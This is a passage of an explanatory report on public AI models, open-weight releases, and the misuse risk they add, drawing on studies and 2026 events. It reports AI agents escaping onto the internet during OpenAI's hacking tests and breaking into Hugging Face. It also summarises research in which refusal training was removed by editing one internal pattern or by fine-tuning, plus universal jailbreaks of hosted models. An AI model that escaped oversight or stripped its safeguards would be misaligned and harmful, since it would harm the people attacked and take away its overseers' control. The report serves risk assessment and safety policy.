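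Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) trained the model Apertus on 15 trillion tokens in 1,811 languages, with about 40% of the data in languages other than English. Website owners can use a file called robots.txt to tell automated programs not to copy their pages. The team also applied the opt-outs in force in January 2025 to copies of the web made in earlier years. It filtered out personal information and toxic text as well. These rules are stricter than those of most developers, but the opt-out did not help website owners who had never heard of robots.txt.

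The team also tried to stop Apertus from memorising texts word for word. They used the Goldfish objective, which leaves out some of the tokens in each passage when scoring the model's predictions during training. The model gets no practice at predicting those tokens, so it tends to make mistakes when reproducing the passage. In the team's tests, the method worked even for passages that the model was trained on 128 times.

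Training the larger model took 6.74 × 10²⁴ calculations and about 6 million chip-hours on Alps, a public supercomputer in Lugano. At a rental price of $2 to $3 per chip-hour, that would cost $12 million to $18 million, not counting staff or failed runs. The team also checked the model for dangerous answers, including on weapons, and decided itself, as most private developers do, that nothing it found should delay the release.

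The team's own results show how Apertus compared with other downloadable models. All figures are percentages.

| Test | Apertus 70B | OLMo 2 32B | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 69.6 | 77.9 | 87.5 | 86.6 |
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 30.8 | 44.3 | 60.3 | 67.8 |
| Knowledge of Switzerland | 67.2 | 62.2 | 74.3 | 70.0 |
| Common sense in many languages | 55.3 | 53.0 | 53.8 | 51.5 |

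Apertus came first only in the multilingual test, by a small margin. Meta's Llama, which was already nine months old, even did better than Apertus on questions about Switzerland that the Swiss team had written. Hernández-Cano and colleagues note that Apertus, unlike most of the other models, had not received extra training through trial and error on problems with checkable answers, a method that improves mathematics and coding.

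Version 1.5 followed on 24 July 2026. It can process images and audio, reason step by step before answering, and handle four times as much text at once. The Zurich digital agency Liip tested it in ZüriCityGPT, a search tool that answers residents' questions about the city. An automated grader rated 15 of 20 answers as good, compared with 13 for the first version, 18 for OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and 19 for the newer GPT-5.6 Luna. Version 1.5 therefore did no better in this test than GPT-4o-mini, a cheap commercial model from 2024, though differences of two or three answers could be chance.

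People downloaded Apertus more than four million times in its first year, according to Ibrahim (2026) in *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* That is respectable for a university project, but Tan and colleagues counted six million downloads of one small Llama model in one month of 2025. Downloads are also a poor measure of use, since one organisation may download the same file many times and others may never run it. The Swiss AI Initiative's *Fully Open Foundation Model for Sovereign AI* provides better evidence of use, reporting that a version of Apertus translates documents for the administration of the canton of Ticino.

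Blick's *Apertus 2.0* reports that the next version is already in training, with a focus on programming, mathematics and tasks that take several steps. The project plans to release it in early 2027.

### Other public programmes

Other governments have chosen different combinations of money, openness and ambition.

| Programme | Public money | Openness | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEA-LION (Singapore) | S$70 million for the national language-model programme | Weights; many versions build on company models whose data are private | Models adapted to Southeast Asian languages |
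| ALIA (Spain) | Government grants and supercomputer time | Weights, code and an account of the data | A 40-billion-weight model for Spanish, Spain's other official languages and other European languages |
| OpenEuroLLM (EU) | €20.6 million from the EU, within a total budget of €37.4 million | Plans to publish weights, code and data | Small research models in 2025; main models due by the project's end in 2028 |
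| OLMo (Ai2, United States) | $75 million over five years from the National Science Foundation, plus $77 million from Nvidia | Weights, code and data | Among the strongest fully open models; OLMo 3 appeared in November 2025 |

The budgets are not directly comparable, because some cover a whole research programme and others leave out computers the state already owned. Independent scores are scarce. The Apertus team's tests are the closest to a common comparison, although the team had an interest in the result. In those tests, OLMo 2 had higher average scores than Apertus 70B for knowledge, mathematics and reasoning, but not for cultural knowledge, with less than half as many weights. Apertus 8B beat Salamandra 7B, a smaller model from the Spanish centre that built ALIA, in all four categories.

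Singapore trained its first SEA-LION models from scratch, then switched to adapting models from Google, Meta and Alibaba. This gave it stronger models for less money, because the companies had already paid for most of the training. But Singapore now depends on those companies for the next model it adapts, and it cannot inspect all the data used to train the current one. It has also adapted Apertus, whose training data it can inspect in full.

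### Distance from the frontier

xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ calculations to train, according to outside estimates. That is more than 70 times as much as Apertus, and Grok 4 is no longer at the frontier. Alps has 10,752 of the chips used for Apertus. If the Swiss team could use all of them for 90 days at the same efficiency, it would reach about 1.8 × 10²⁵ calculations, still less than a twentieth of the estimate for Grok 4. Other scientists would have to do without the machine in the meantime.

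The spending gap is even larger. According to the white paper, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Apple spent about $218 billion on physical infrastructure in 2024. At that rate, they would spend the equivalent of OpenEuroLLM's three-year budget in less than two hours. Much of their infrastructure serves customers rather than training models, but a public project on the present scale still cannot match them.

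Computing power explains only part of the gap. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model with about half as many calculations as Apertus used and released it nine months earlier, yet V3 scored far higher on general knowledge and mathematics. DeepSeek used a design that activates only a small part of the model for each token, and it trained more on problems with checkable answers. Public laboratories can copy much of this, so Apertus 2.0 may catch up with some older private models. Catching up with the best current models would require more money as well as better methods.

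None of these projects has produced a model that matches the best private ones. According to the supercomputing centre CSCS (2026), the builders of Apertus wanted a trustworthy and transparent model and never aimed to match the best private ones. Public projects have done better at goals such as trustworthiness and transparency.

The clearest success of publicly funded models is research access. When Apertus or OLMo answers a question correctly, researchers can search the training data to help tell whether the model worked out the answer or had already seen the question. They can't do this with most open-weight models. They can also use the intermediate versions to see when during training an ability or a bias appeared.

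The results on language coverage are mixed. Apertus includes far more languages than most models, and SEA-LION serves languages that American companies long neglected. But the need for public models can disappear as private ones improve. Sweden trained GPT-SW3 partly because ChatGPT was poor at Swedish, a weakness that a later version of ChatGPT could fix. The case for public models is stronger for languages with few speakers, such as Romansh, because companies have little to gain from serving them.

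Public models have also made their users less dependent on suppliers. Imanol Schlag, one of the leaders of the Apertus project, told an audience in Zurich that access to foreign AI is not guaranteed, and Blick gives the example of Anthropic withdrawing Claude in June 2026 because of American export controls. A downloaded copy of Apertus avoids this risk, but it can replace a foreign model only for tasks it does well enough. Ibrahim reports that it still lags behind other open-weight models at carrying out several steps on its own.

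### Who pays to run a free model?

A Swiss town that wanted to give its residents a free chatbot based on Apertus 70B might rent four chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. That would hold the model's weights, which take up about 140 gigabytes in their usual format, and leave room for the conversations. At $2.50 per chip-hour, the chips would cost about $88,000 a year, whether ten or ten thousand people used the chatbot. The town would also need someone to connect the model to current information, install updates, block abuse and answer complaints. Tan and colleagues point out that commercial services include this work in their price, while a downloaded model comes without it.

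Commercial hosts can do this for towns that are willing to pay. More than ten providers offer Apertus, including the telecoms company Swisscom. The Swiss company Proton also offers version 1.5 in its assistant, Lumo, and users can agree to share anonymised chats with the research team. Open developers rarely learn from the people who use their models, and the shared chats partly solve this problem. But this depends on people choosing Apertus when better models are available.

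The Public AI Inference Utility tries to provide a non-profit alternative. Anyone can chat with Apertus 1.5 there, and developers can connect their own programs to it (Public AI, *With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland*, 2026). When the service started in 2025, it relied on computing time donated by public institutions and companies, and its operators hoped for long-term government support. Donations are enough to demonstrate a service, but a hospital or tax office needs a provider that is contractually obliged to keep it running.

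Public funding also pays for some model hosting for researchers. The US National Deep Inference Fabric runs open-weight models on shared computers, so researchers can examine and change what happens inside the models without running the hardware themselves. This kind of hosting is easier to justify than a free public chatbot because commercial services rarely offer the same access.

### Would buying access do more good?

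A government could spend the same money on using a better private model. Renting chips for Apertus's main training run would cost about $15 million, not including the cost of running the model to answer requests. At Kimi K3.1 Pro's launch prices, a request with 1,000 tokens of input and 500 of output costs 0.7 cents, so $15 million would pay for about 2.1 billion such requests, or roughly 240 for every person in Switzerland.

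Sitaraman and Parek accept that buying is faster, but warn that it can strengthen dominant companies and leave officials without the expertise to judge what they are buying. Tan and colleagues add that a supplier can change its terms or withdraw its service. These are good reasons not to depend on one contract, but they don't show that a government has to train its own model. It could run a copy of Kimi K3.1 Pro on a public supercomputer instead.

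Public computing power would also be useful beyond language models, in fields such as climate science and biology. But according to the white paper, many public schemes lack clear criteria for deciding who gets it. Public schemes also don't always reduce dependence on companies. The US pilot of a National AI Research Resource, which gives researchers computing time and access to models, relied mainly on donations from companies such as Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic when Sitaraman and Parek described it.

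A government that mainly wants to give its citizens good AI services therefore gets more for its money by buying access to a model or hosting a strong open-weight one. Training a model makes sense for research, for neglected languages and as insurance. A country that has trained one keeps a team that could train another if foreign companies stopped publishing their weights. That insurance looked more valuable after Alibaba kept Qwen4-Max closed, but a team that can only build models well behind the frontier would replace only part of what the country had lost.

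## What does releasing the weights achieve, and what does it rule out?

A government can host a strong open-weight model only if a developer has published one. In July 2026 the American company Hugging Face urgently needed such a model to investigate a break-in by AI agents that had escaped onto the internet while OpenAI was testing them for hacking ability. Hugging Face's staff first tried a commercial hosted model, but its safeguards blocked them. They then used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, according to The Indian Express' *Why Anthropic backs open-weight AI models*.

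### What a copy allows

Someone who downloads the weights can run the model on their own or rented computers. Requests and answers then stay on those computers and do not pass through the developer's.

Anyone who has the weights can also look inside the model. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and each layer produces numbers that the next one uses. A researcher can record these numbers, change some of them and see how the model's answer changes.

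Anyone who has the weights can fine-tune the model on any data, such as a hospital's own letters, without asking permission. If the model is hosted, the provider decides which methods and purposes to allow.

Finally, a downloaded copy keeps working if the developer withdraws the model. Anthropic's customers had no such protection when the US government pulled Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic's open-weights silence after its own Fable 5 ban*).

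### Prices and competition

*The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) studied OpenRouter, a website that handles just under 1% of the market and sells software developers access to hundreds of open and closed models. Between May and September 2025, open models cost an average of 23 cents per million tokens and closed models $1.86. Open models scored about 90% as high as closed ones on a test of graduate-level science, yet closed models accounted for about 80% of the tokens and 96% of the revenue.

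Competition between hosts explains part of the price difference. Sixteen companies offered DeepSeek-V3, while all five hosts of Claude Sonnet 4 charged the same price, which suggests Anthropic set it. But among open models, the number of hosts was only weakly related to price, with a correlation of −0.23.

Nagle and Yue also estimated how much customers could save by switching. For each week from June to August 2025, they took every closed model in use and looked for an open one that scored higher on a given test and cost less. Alibaba's Qwen 235B, for example, beat OpenAI's GPT-4.1 by 75% to 67% on the science test and cost 18 cents per million tokens instead of $2. Where they found such a model, they assumed all of the closed model's use moved to it and multiplied the number of tokens by the price difference. They did this with four tests and three ways of choosing among qualifying open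 models. The savings were 57% to 80% of all spending on OpenRouter. Applying the median, 70.6%, to an estimated market of $35.1 billion gives their main estimate of $24.8 billion in savings for 2025.

The market estimate is shaky. It starts from $8.6 billion of spending in the first half of the year and assumes exponential growth, which would require customers to spend about three times as much in the second half. With no growth, the saving would be about $12 billion. The method also assumes that a model with a better test score would do the customer's job at least as well. Nagle, who is also chief economist of the Linux Foundation, an open-source organisation, acknowledges in Eastwood's *AI open models have benefits. So why aren't they more widely used?* that the figure leaves out the cost of switching. That cost can be high for a company that has built its software around one model. Customers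 could also get some of the saving by choosing a cheaper closed model.

The same study gives a better measure of what open models already save their users. If those users had to switch to the cheapest closed model that was at least as good, they would pay between $350 million and $1.23 billion more a year. This estimate leaves out models people run on their own computers and any reduction in closed models' prices caused by competition from open ones.

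Developers have used open models much more since then. By mid-2026, open-weight models produced 69.1% of the tokens on OpenRouter that the venture investor Tomasz Tunguz could classify as open or closed, up from about 21% in the summer of 2025. At average 2025 prices, that share of the tokens would bring in about 22% of the revenue. OpenRouter's customers can switch between models unusually easily, and Tunguz notes that open models still account for only a fraction of all use.

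The strongest open models are not especially cheap, either. At launch, Moonshot charged $2 per million input tokens for Kimi K3.1 Pro, more than the average price of closed models in Nagle and Yue's study. Other hosts may charge less than Moonshot, but their prices still have to cover the cost of chips.

### Research, privacy and independence

Some safety research is impossible without the weights. In 2024 Andy Arditi and colleagues examined how 13 open-weight chat models refuse harmful requests. They found that refusal depended largely on a single pattern in each model's internal numbers. When they removed the pattern, the model stopped refusing harmful requests, and when they added it, the model refused harmless ones. The finding showed how little it took to undo safety training, and it gave other people a cheap way to do so. Hugging Face now hosts thousands of versions of open models from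 which someone has deliberately removed the safeguards, according to Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*

Research like this doesn't require a developer to give everyone the weights. The National Deep Inference Fabric already supports such work on shared computers, and a developer could offer similar access to a closed model. But the developer would then choose who could study its model and could refuse its critics.

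Releasing the weights can improve privacy by letting users run the model on their own computers. A hospital that does this need not send patients' details to a developer that stores prompts for 30 days. If the hospital rents an open-weight model from a cloud company, that company handles the requests instead. Most people could run only a small model themselves. Meta's Muse Glimmer, released in August 2026, has 30 billion weights and needs 24 to 32 gigabytes of memory, so it fits on a powerful personal computer, according to Financial Express' *Meta launches AI model that runs on your PC*.

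Having a copy of the weights also protects a company if a foreign supplier changes its terms, but not if the company's own government restricts the model's use. In July 2026 some American officials were reportedly considering a ban on the use of Chinese open-weight models by American companies. Under such a ban, a company would have had to stop using its copy even though the file still worked.

### What the developer gives up

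A developer that hosts its model can monitor requests, close accounts, add filters when users get round the existing ones, and replace a faulty model for every customer at once.

These powers don't make hosted models safe. The non-profit FAR.AI found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, techniques for getting past safeguards on many kinds of request, in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. But as The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* points out, xAI and Google can respond by changing their services. Z.ai can change its own GLM-5.2 service, but not the copies that other people run.

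A developer can publish a corrected version of an open-weight model, but it cannot make anyone install it. The technology industry's July open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026), argues that openness may benefit AI safety as it has software security, because more people can find and fix problems. The comparison works for flaws that hurt the user, since a bank installs a security update to protect itself. It is weaker for safeguards against misuse, which protect other people from the user, because someone planning an attack has no reason to install a better one.

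The signatories accept that developers cannot control weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. The loss of control is permanent because weights are easy to copy and one surviving copy is enough to make more. The file doesn't expire, and it runs without contacting the developer. A court could order Hugging Face to remove a model, which would stop some casual users, but anyone who already had a copy could pass it on. Large models need expensive chips, which limits who can use them today, but more people will be able to run the same file as chips improve.

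A leak has the same effect as an open release, but without the developer's consent. Meta offered its first Llama model only to approved researchers in February 2023, and within about two weeks someone had posted the weights for anyone to download. Someone who steals a closed model's weights can also misuse the model without monitoring or account bans. If the thief doesn't share the weights, the public gets none of the benefits of openness. The signatories are therefore right that closed models are not inherently safe. Still, good security gives a developer some chance of keeping its weights private, which it gives up by publishing them.

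### Open weights and open source

Releasing the weights alone does not meet the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI. Under the definition, anyone must be free to use the system for any purpose without asking permission, to study and modify it, and to share it with or without changes. So the developer must also provide the full code for training and running the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Kimi K3's licence would be enough to disqualify it, because large hosts need Moonshot's permission to sell access to the model.

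Developers must share the training data that they legally can, and say where to get any other data that people can find or buy. They may withhold data such as medical records if they describe them in detail. The description should allow a hospital to build a dataset with the same structure from its own patients' records. Some critics want every developer to publish all its data, because otherwise nobody else can fully reproduce or check the system. The Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* replies that this would confine open-source AI to a tiny niche and exclude fields such as medicine.

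When volunteers tried out the definition on existing models, Ai2's OLMo and the research group EleutherAI's Pythia passed, while Meta's Llama 2 and Mistral's Mixtral did not. The definition has no safety requirements, so a dangerous model could pass.

The table shows which activities need more than the weights.

| Activity | Ordinary hosted access | Weights only | Weights, code and data |
|---|---|---|---|
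| Run the model privately | No | Yes | Yes |
| Fine-tune it | If the host allows it | Yes | Yes |
| Record and change its internal numbers | No | Yes | Yes |
| Keep it after the developer withdraws it | No | Yes | Yes |
| Check whether a test question was in the training data | No | Rarely | Yes |
| Retrain it without disputed data | No | No | Yes, with enough chips |

Most of the commercial benefits require only the weights. Training data and code matter more for science and for people who want to know whether a developer used their work. A description of the data helps with retraining, but researchers need the text itself to search it for a test question.

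### Does openness spread power?

In an August 2026 essay, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called for "balance of power as the foundation of safety", as quoted in Washington Examiner's *Zuckerberg frames AI superintelligence as the great democratizer*. He warned that if a few people, companies or governments controlled superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, everyone else would be worse off, according to Chan (2026) in *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes an open-source approach on AI*.

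Publishing the weights takes some power from the developer, who can no longer cut off every user or set the price alone. But Kimi K3 needs hardware that few organisations own, so cloud companies and governments gain the most, while ordinary users gain a choice of hosts. That choice is valuable, but it falls well short of a balance of power. Someone running Muse Glimmer at home has one copy of a model with roughly a ninetieth as many weights as Kimi K3.1 Pro, while a company with a large data centre can run thousands of copies of a better model.

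The developer also keeps its staff, its newest unreleased models and the option to stop publishing. In July 2025, Zuckerberg said that Meta had to be careful about what it open-sourced (Nolan, 2025, *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful’*). Meta moved away from open models after Llama 4 was poorly received, then returned to them with Muse Glimmer a year later.

Companies usually publish weights out of self-interest. *Competing for the Future of AI* (Jamison and Yu, 2026) uses Hugging Face data to estimate that the short-term benefits of openness cover less than half of its immediate cost to developers, and concludes that longer-term considerations drive the decision. Governments have their own aims. China's president, Xi Jinping, has backed open weights, and Nagle warns that American influence may decline if poorer countries can get strong open models only from China. These motives make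 future releases less certain, because interests change, but they don't make weights that are already published any less useful.

### What developers and their critics want

The industry letter appeared after Kimi K3 had nearly matched the performance of American frontier models. Its signatories asked policymakers to avoid premature restrictions on open models and to fund computing power and shared datasets. They included Nvidia, which sells chips to people who run open models. Google and OpenAI, which keep their best models closed, also signed, but this did not commit them to publishing anything.

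Meta also wants fewer restrictions on training data and on distillation (training one model on another's outputs). Zuckerberg promised to publish a version of the more powerful Muse Spark 1.2 and to let independent directors approve the safety criteria for releases, according to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026).

Chinese developers have shown their positions mainly through what they release. Moonshot publishes its best model but charges large hosts, and Alibaba has started to withhold some models. Z.ai published no safety framework for GLM-5.2.

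EleutherAI, Mozilla and Hugging Face also signed the letter, even though it defends open weights without asking developers to publish their data. After the July attack, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argued that systems which stop one attack can fend off millions more. Henry Papadatos of the non-profit SaferAI called this overstated, because a hospital can't change tactics within a week as criminals can.

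Anthropic was the only major American developer that did not sign. In Anthropic's *Our position on open-weights models*, Dario Amodei opposes banning open-weight models and calls those without dangerous capabilities a public good. He agrees that open-weight models widen access, give customers more control and increase competition, at least for some uses. But he disputes that they necessarily make safeguards easier to develop or help defenders more than attackers. He argues that a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while defences could take years to build. He therefore wants mandatory safety tests before release for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, in China as well as the United States.

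Amodei also wants to block sales of powerful chips to China and stop large-scale distillation, which would slow some of Anthropic's competitors. His commercial interest is a reason to check his claims about attackers and defenders against evidence of what open models add to the tools attackers already have.

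## How much misuse risk does an open release add?

An attacker who cannot download a new model still has search engines, ordinary hacking tools, older open models and any closed model whose safeguards fail. The marginal risk of a release is the harm it adds beyond what would happen anyway:

marginal risk = expected harm with the release − expected harm without it

Expected harm is the probability of each harmful event multiplied by the damage it would do, summed over all the events. If a release raises the yearly chance of a $1 billion cyberattack from 2% to 3%, the expected harm rises from $20 million to $30 million a year, so the marginal risk is $10 million a year. Marginal risk can be negative if a model helps defenders more than attackers.

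Catastrophic attacks are so rare that nobody has reliable probabilities for them. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) point out in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* that comparing a model with a baseline is generally easier than measuring the total risk. Most of the evidence therefore compares what models, or the people using them, can do, which is only a rough guide to harm.

### Six steps

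*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) proposes a six-step method, adapted from threat analysis in computer security, for judging the marginal risk of open models. The table summarises how the paper applies this method to automated searches for software flaws.

| Step | Answer in early 2024 |
|---|---|
| Name the threat and the attackers | Hackers, small groups or states use a model to find flaws in other people's software |
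| Describe the risk without open models | Attackers already have automated search tools, and they need only one flaw while defenders have to deal with all of them |
| Describe the existing defences | Defenders run the same tools, reward outsiders who report flaws, and use several layers of protection |
| Look for evidence of added risk | No known case of attackers succeeding with open models; developers of closed models also struggle to tell attackers from defenders |
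| Ask how easily defenders could respond | Fairly easily, because models can help them find flaws and spot attacks |
| State the assumptions | Defenders keep better access to the best tools and invest in using them, and better models do not upset the balance |

Kapoor and colleagues concluded that the marginal risk was low. That may no longer be true, because open models have become much better at hacking since 2024 and the assumptions in the last row are now in doubt.

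Kapoor and colleagues applied the same steps to sexual images of real people made without their consent and reached the opposite conclusion, judging the marginal risk considerable. People could already make such images with Photoshop, but open image models made it much easier for non-experts, and anyone could fine-tune a model to depict a particular person. Many of these models run on a laptop or phone, so restricting them is no longer feasible. Kapoor and colleagues recommended action against the specially adapted models and the sites that spread the images.

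They also checked seven earlier studies of misuse, on subjects from email scams to biological weapons. Six had left out part of the analysis, so they didn't show how much risk, if any, open models had added. Several of the 25 authors worked for organisations that build or host open models, including Meta, EleutherAI and Hugging Face. The group acknowledges that its method doesn't weigh a release's harm against its benefits and can't cover kinds of misuse that nobody has thought of.

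### Misuse that has already happened

Altered open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse images, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026). This is strong evidence that open release adds harm, because the people who make these images depend on being able to alter a model and run it without supervision.

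The evidence on text models is weaker. Casper and colleagues cite research that found versions of open models fine-tuned for malicious tasks. This shows that some people want to misuse open models, but not how many attacks succeeded because of these versions, or whether the attackers could have used other tools.

Counts of known incidents also make open models look safer than they are. The developer of a hosted model can search its records for misuse and publish what it finds. Nobody has such records for downloaded copies, so an attack with an open model is counted only if investigators work out which model the attacker used.

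### OpenAI's worst-case test

Developers of open models have usually tested whether the released version refuses harmful requests, although anyone with the weights can change this behavior. Before OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues instead tried to make it as dangerous as they could, as described in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025). They assumed a skilled attacker who could spend millions of dollars on computing power but could not train a comparable model from scratch.

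They first trained the model to stop refusing unsafe requests. Its refusals fell to nearly zero, and it lost none of its general ability. They then trained one version in biology, using a web browser and expert material, and another in hacking, using 264 practice problems, mostly from competitions.

In biology, the altered gpt-oss generally did better than three open models (DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3), though often only slightly. It did worse than OpenAI's closed model o3 on all but one of the company's own tests. In tests by the non-profit SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1. It beat human experts on some written questions but not at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures.

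The extra training hardly improved the altered model's hacking, which was compared only with o3's. Neither model completed any attack on a simulated network without hints. Most of the altered model's failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing its time badly or giving up too soon, rather than a lack of hacking knowledge.

OpenAI had already rated o3 below its "High" risk level, which a model reaches in biology if it gives beginners meaningful help to create a known biological threat. The altered gpt-oss was weaker than o3 overall and only slightly better than the open models people could already download. Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing it would add a small amount of biological risk, and this contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights. In the ICLR 2026 version of their paper, they call the net new harm "limited".

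The comparison with other open models supports that conclusion better than the comparison with o3 does. Wallace and colleagues did not give the other open models the same dangerous training, so they probably overstated gpt-oss's lead. A downloadable model with o3's skills would be more useful to an attacker than o3 itself, because OpenAI could monitor o3 and close accounts. OpenAI was also already treating ChatGPT Agent as "High" in biology, so o3 was no longer its most worrying model in that area.

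A determined attacker might have drawn more capability out of gpt-oss than OpenAI did. Wallace and colleagues used fairly small sets of training problems and simple software tools, and they did not restore the biological texts that OpenAI had removed from the original training data. OpenAI was also testing its own model. Still, the test was much more demanding than checking for refusals, and other developers could copy it before a release.

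### A trial with beginners

A model that answers biology questions well may still be of little use to a beginner in a laboratory. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use only the internet. The models ran without the filters that normally screen for dangerous requests.

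For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together resembled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed all three central tasks, which was the study's main measure. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group each person was in.

The trial had only nine successes in total, so it could easily have missed a real effect. If AI had doubled the odds of success, a trial with so few successes would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it. Hong and colleagues had expected success rates of 40% with AI and 19% without, but the tasks turned out to be much harder.

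Other results slightly favoured AI. In the cell-growing task, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the others, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also got further at 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked. Across all the tasks combined, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had succeeded, so it is weaker evidence than the main result.

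The trial is good evidence that AI did not turn most beginners into competent virologists in mid-2025. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. But the result doesn't settle how much risk newer models pose, since they may make fewer mistakes. The trial's models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and beginners couldn't always spot these errors. People are also learning to use AI better, and 40% of the AI group never showed a model a picture of their work. Trained biologists might gain more than beginners because they can recognise bad answers and ask better questions.

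On the other hand, the researchers provided a fully equipped laboratory. A real attacker would have to find the equipment and materials and combine all the steps, so success in the trial would not have shown that someone could make a weapon. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results to estimate the worst case.

The trial compared AI with the internet, not open models with closed ones. But people can now download models about as capable as those the participants used. GPT-5, which participants could use for the last two weeks of the trial, scores 150 on an index of general capability from the research organisation Epoch AI. The open model Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scores about 152.

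### How far behind are open models?

The marginal risk of an open release depends partly on how soon someone else would have published a similar model, and closed models give an early indication of what open ones will be able to do. Researchers measure the gap between them in months by finding when a closed model first reached an open model's score. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026, on GitHub) gives the example of GLM-5.2, which scored 51 on the Artificial Analysis index in June 2026. The closed model GPT-5.4 had reached that score 3.4 months earlier, but by June the best closed model scored 60.

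Epoch AI calculated an average gap of 4 months, or 8 points on its own index, for the leading open models released between January and May 2026. Its earlier estimate was 3 months and 7 points. Individual scores are uncertain. Kimi K2.6's, for example, could plausibly be anywhere from 148 to 159. The estimates also depend on the choice of tests. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, found that public tests understate the gap by almost half compared with private ones, though poor hosting of open models may have lowered some of their private-test scores.

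In July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which compares the hacking ability of open-weight and closed models. AISI gave each model 70 short tasks, ranging from ones a technically minded beginner could do to ones that need more than ten years' experience. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released 4 months before it, and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched a closed model released 5 months before it.

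AISI also tested whether models could carry out a long attack on their own. In one simulation, attacking a company network required 32 steps, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a closed model released almost 7 months earlier. AISI treats this result as weaker evidence because it had fewer simulations of this kind. The simulations also had no defenders, so a real company should be harder to break into. However, AISI made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open models, and a determined attacker might do better with them.

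The open models were also cheaper. A full attempt at the simulated attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which did not get as far. Epoch AI's research list, *Open-weight models*, gives a more recent estimate of the gap in hacking ability, based on GLM-5.3.

| Source | What it measured | Gap in months |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General capability | 3 |
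| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General capability | 4 |
| AISI, July 2026 | Short hacking tasks | 4 to 5 |
| AISI, July 2026 | Long simulated attacks | Almost 7 for the best open model |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking ability | 6 to 7 |

AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months in hacking ability through most of 2025, so by its measure the gap had narrowed. Epoch AI's October figure comes from different tests, so it isn't evidence that the gap has since widened. If the gap stays at 6 to 7 months, an open model will match the "Critical"-tier hacking ability of September's GPT-6 Astra by about March or April 2027. That is only an extrapolation, and AISI warns that its results do not predict whether open models will repeat the large jumps closed models made in April 2026.

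### Does the gap give defenders time?

Suppose a capability causes 10 incidents a month once anyone can download a model that has it, and an open release makes such a model available 4 months sooner. The release adds about 40 incidents, because any after those 4 months would have happened anyway. If nobody else would have published a similar model for a year, the release adds about 120. If attackers would have caused 6 of the 10 monthly incidents with older tools, a 4-month advance adds only 16.

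This calculation leaves out what defenders do in the meantime. AISI argues that the gap gives them time to prepare, because they can use the best closed models before attackers get similar abilities without safeguards. Suppose defenders need 6 months after a closed model launches to fix the flaws it can find. If a comparable open model follows after 4 months, attackers have 2 months to cause about 20 incidents. If it follows after 7 months, defenders have already fixed those flaws.

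Defenders can use this time only if closed developers keep attackers out without also blocking defenders. In July, one hosted model blocked a defender, Hugging Face. Open models can also help defenders. The Next Web reports that Cisco has released Antares, a set of open-weight models that search code for vulnerabilities.

A security fix doesn't protect users until they install it, and once published, it can show attackers where the flaw is. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could turn published fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update. It did this for six releases, at a cost of about $1,000 each. Software makers may therefore need to shorten the delay between publishing a fix and delivering it, as well as find flaws sooner.

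A gap of a few months between open and closed models would help much less against biological weapons if defences take years to build, as Amodei expects. Whether the gap is long enough therefore depends on the danger.

### Comparing each release with the last

OpenAI judged gpt-oss partly by comparing it with open models that were already available. If every developer does this, the total risk can rise substantially without any single release looking dangerous.

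Suppose a developer may publish a model if its dangerous capability is no more than 5 points above that of the best open model available. If five developers publish one after another and each adds 4 points, all five models pass, but the last is 20 points above the starting level. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls this a "boiling frog" scenario, and Wallace and colleagues warned that a series of open releases could reach a high or critical level in this way.

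Small gains have also added up in the general capability of open models. On Epoch AI's index, DeepSeek R1 scored 142.2 in May 2025, and four successively stronger open models scored 145.8, 146.5, 148.2 and 151.6 over the following 11 months. Each gain was under 4 points, but together they came to 9.4. Each model's margin of error overlaps with the next one's, but the margins of the first and last models don't overlap. The index doesn't measure dangerous capability.

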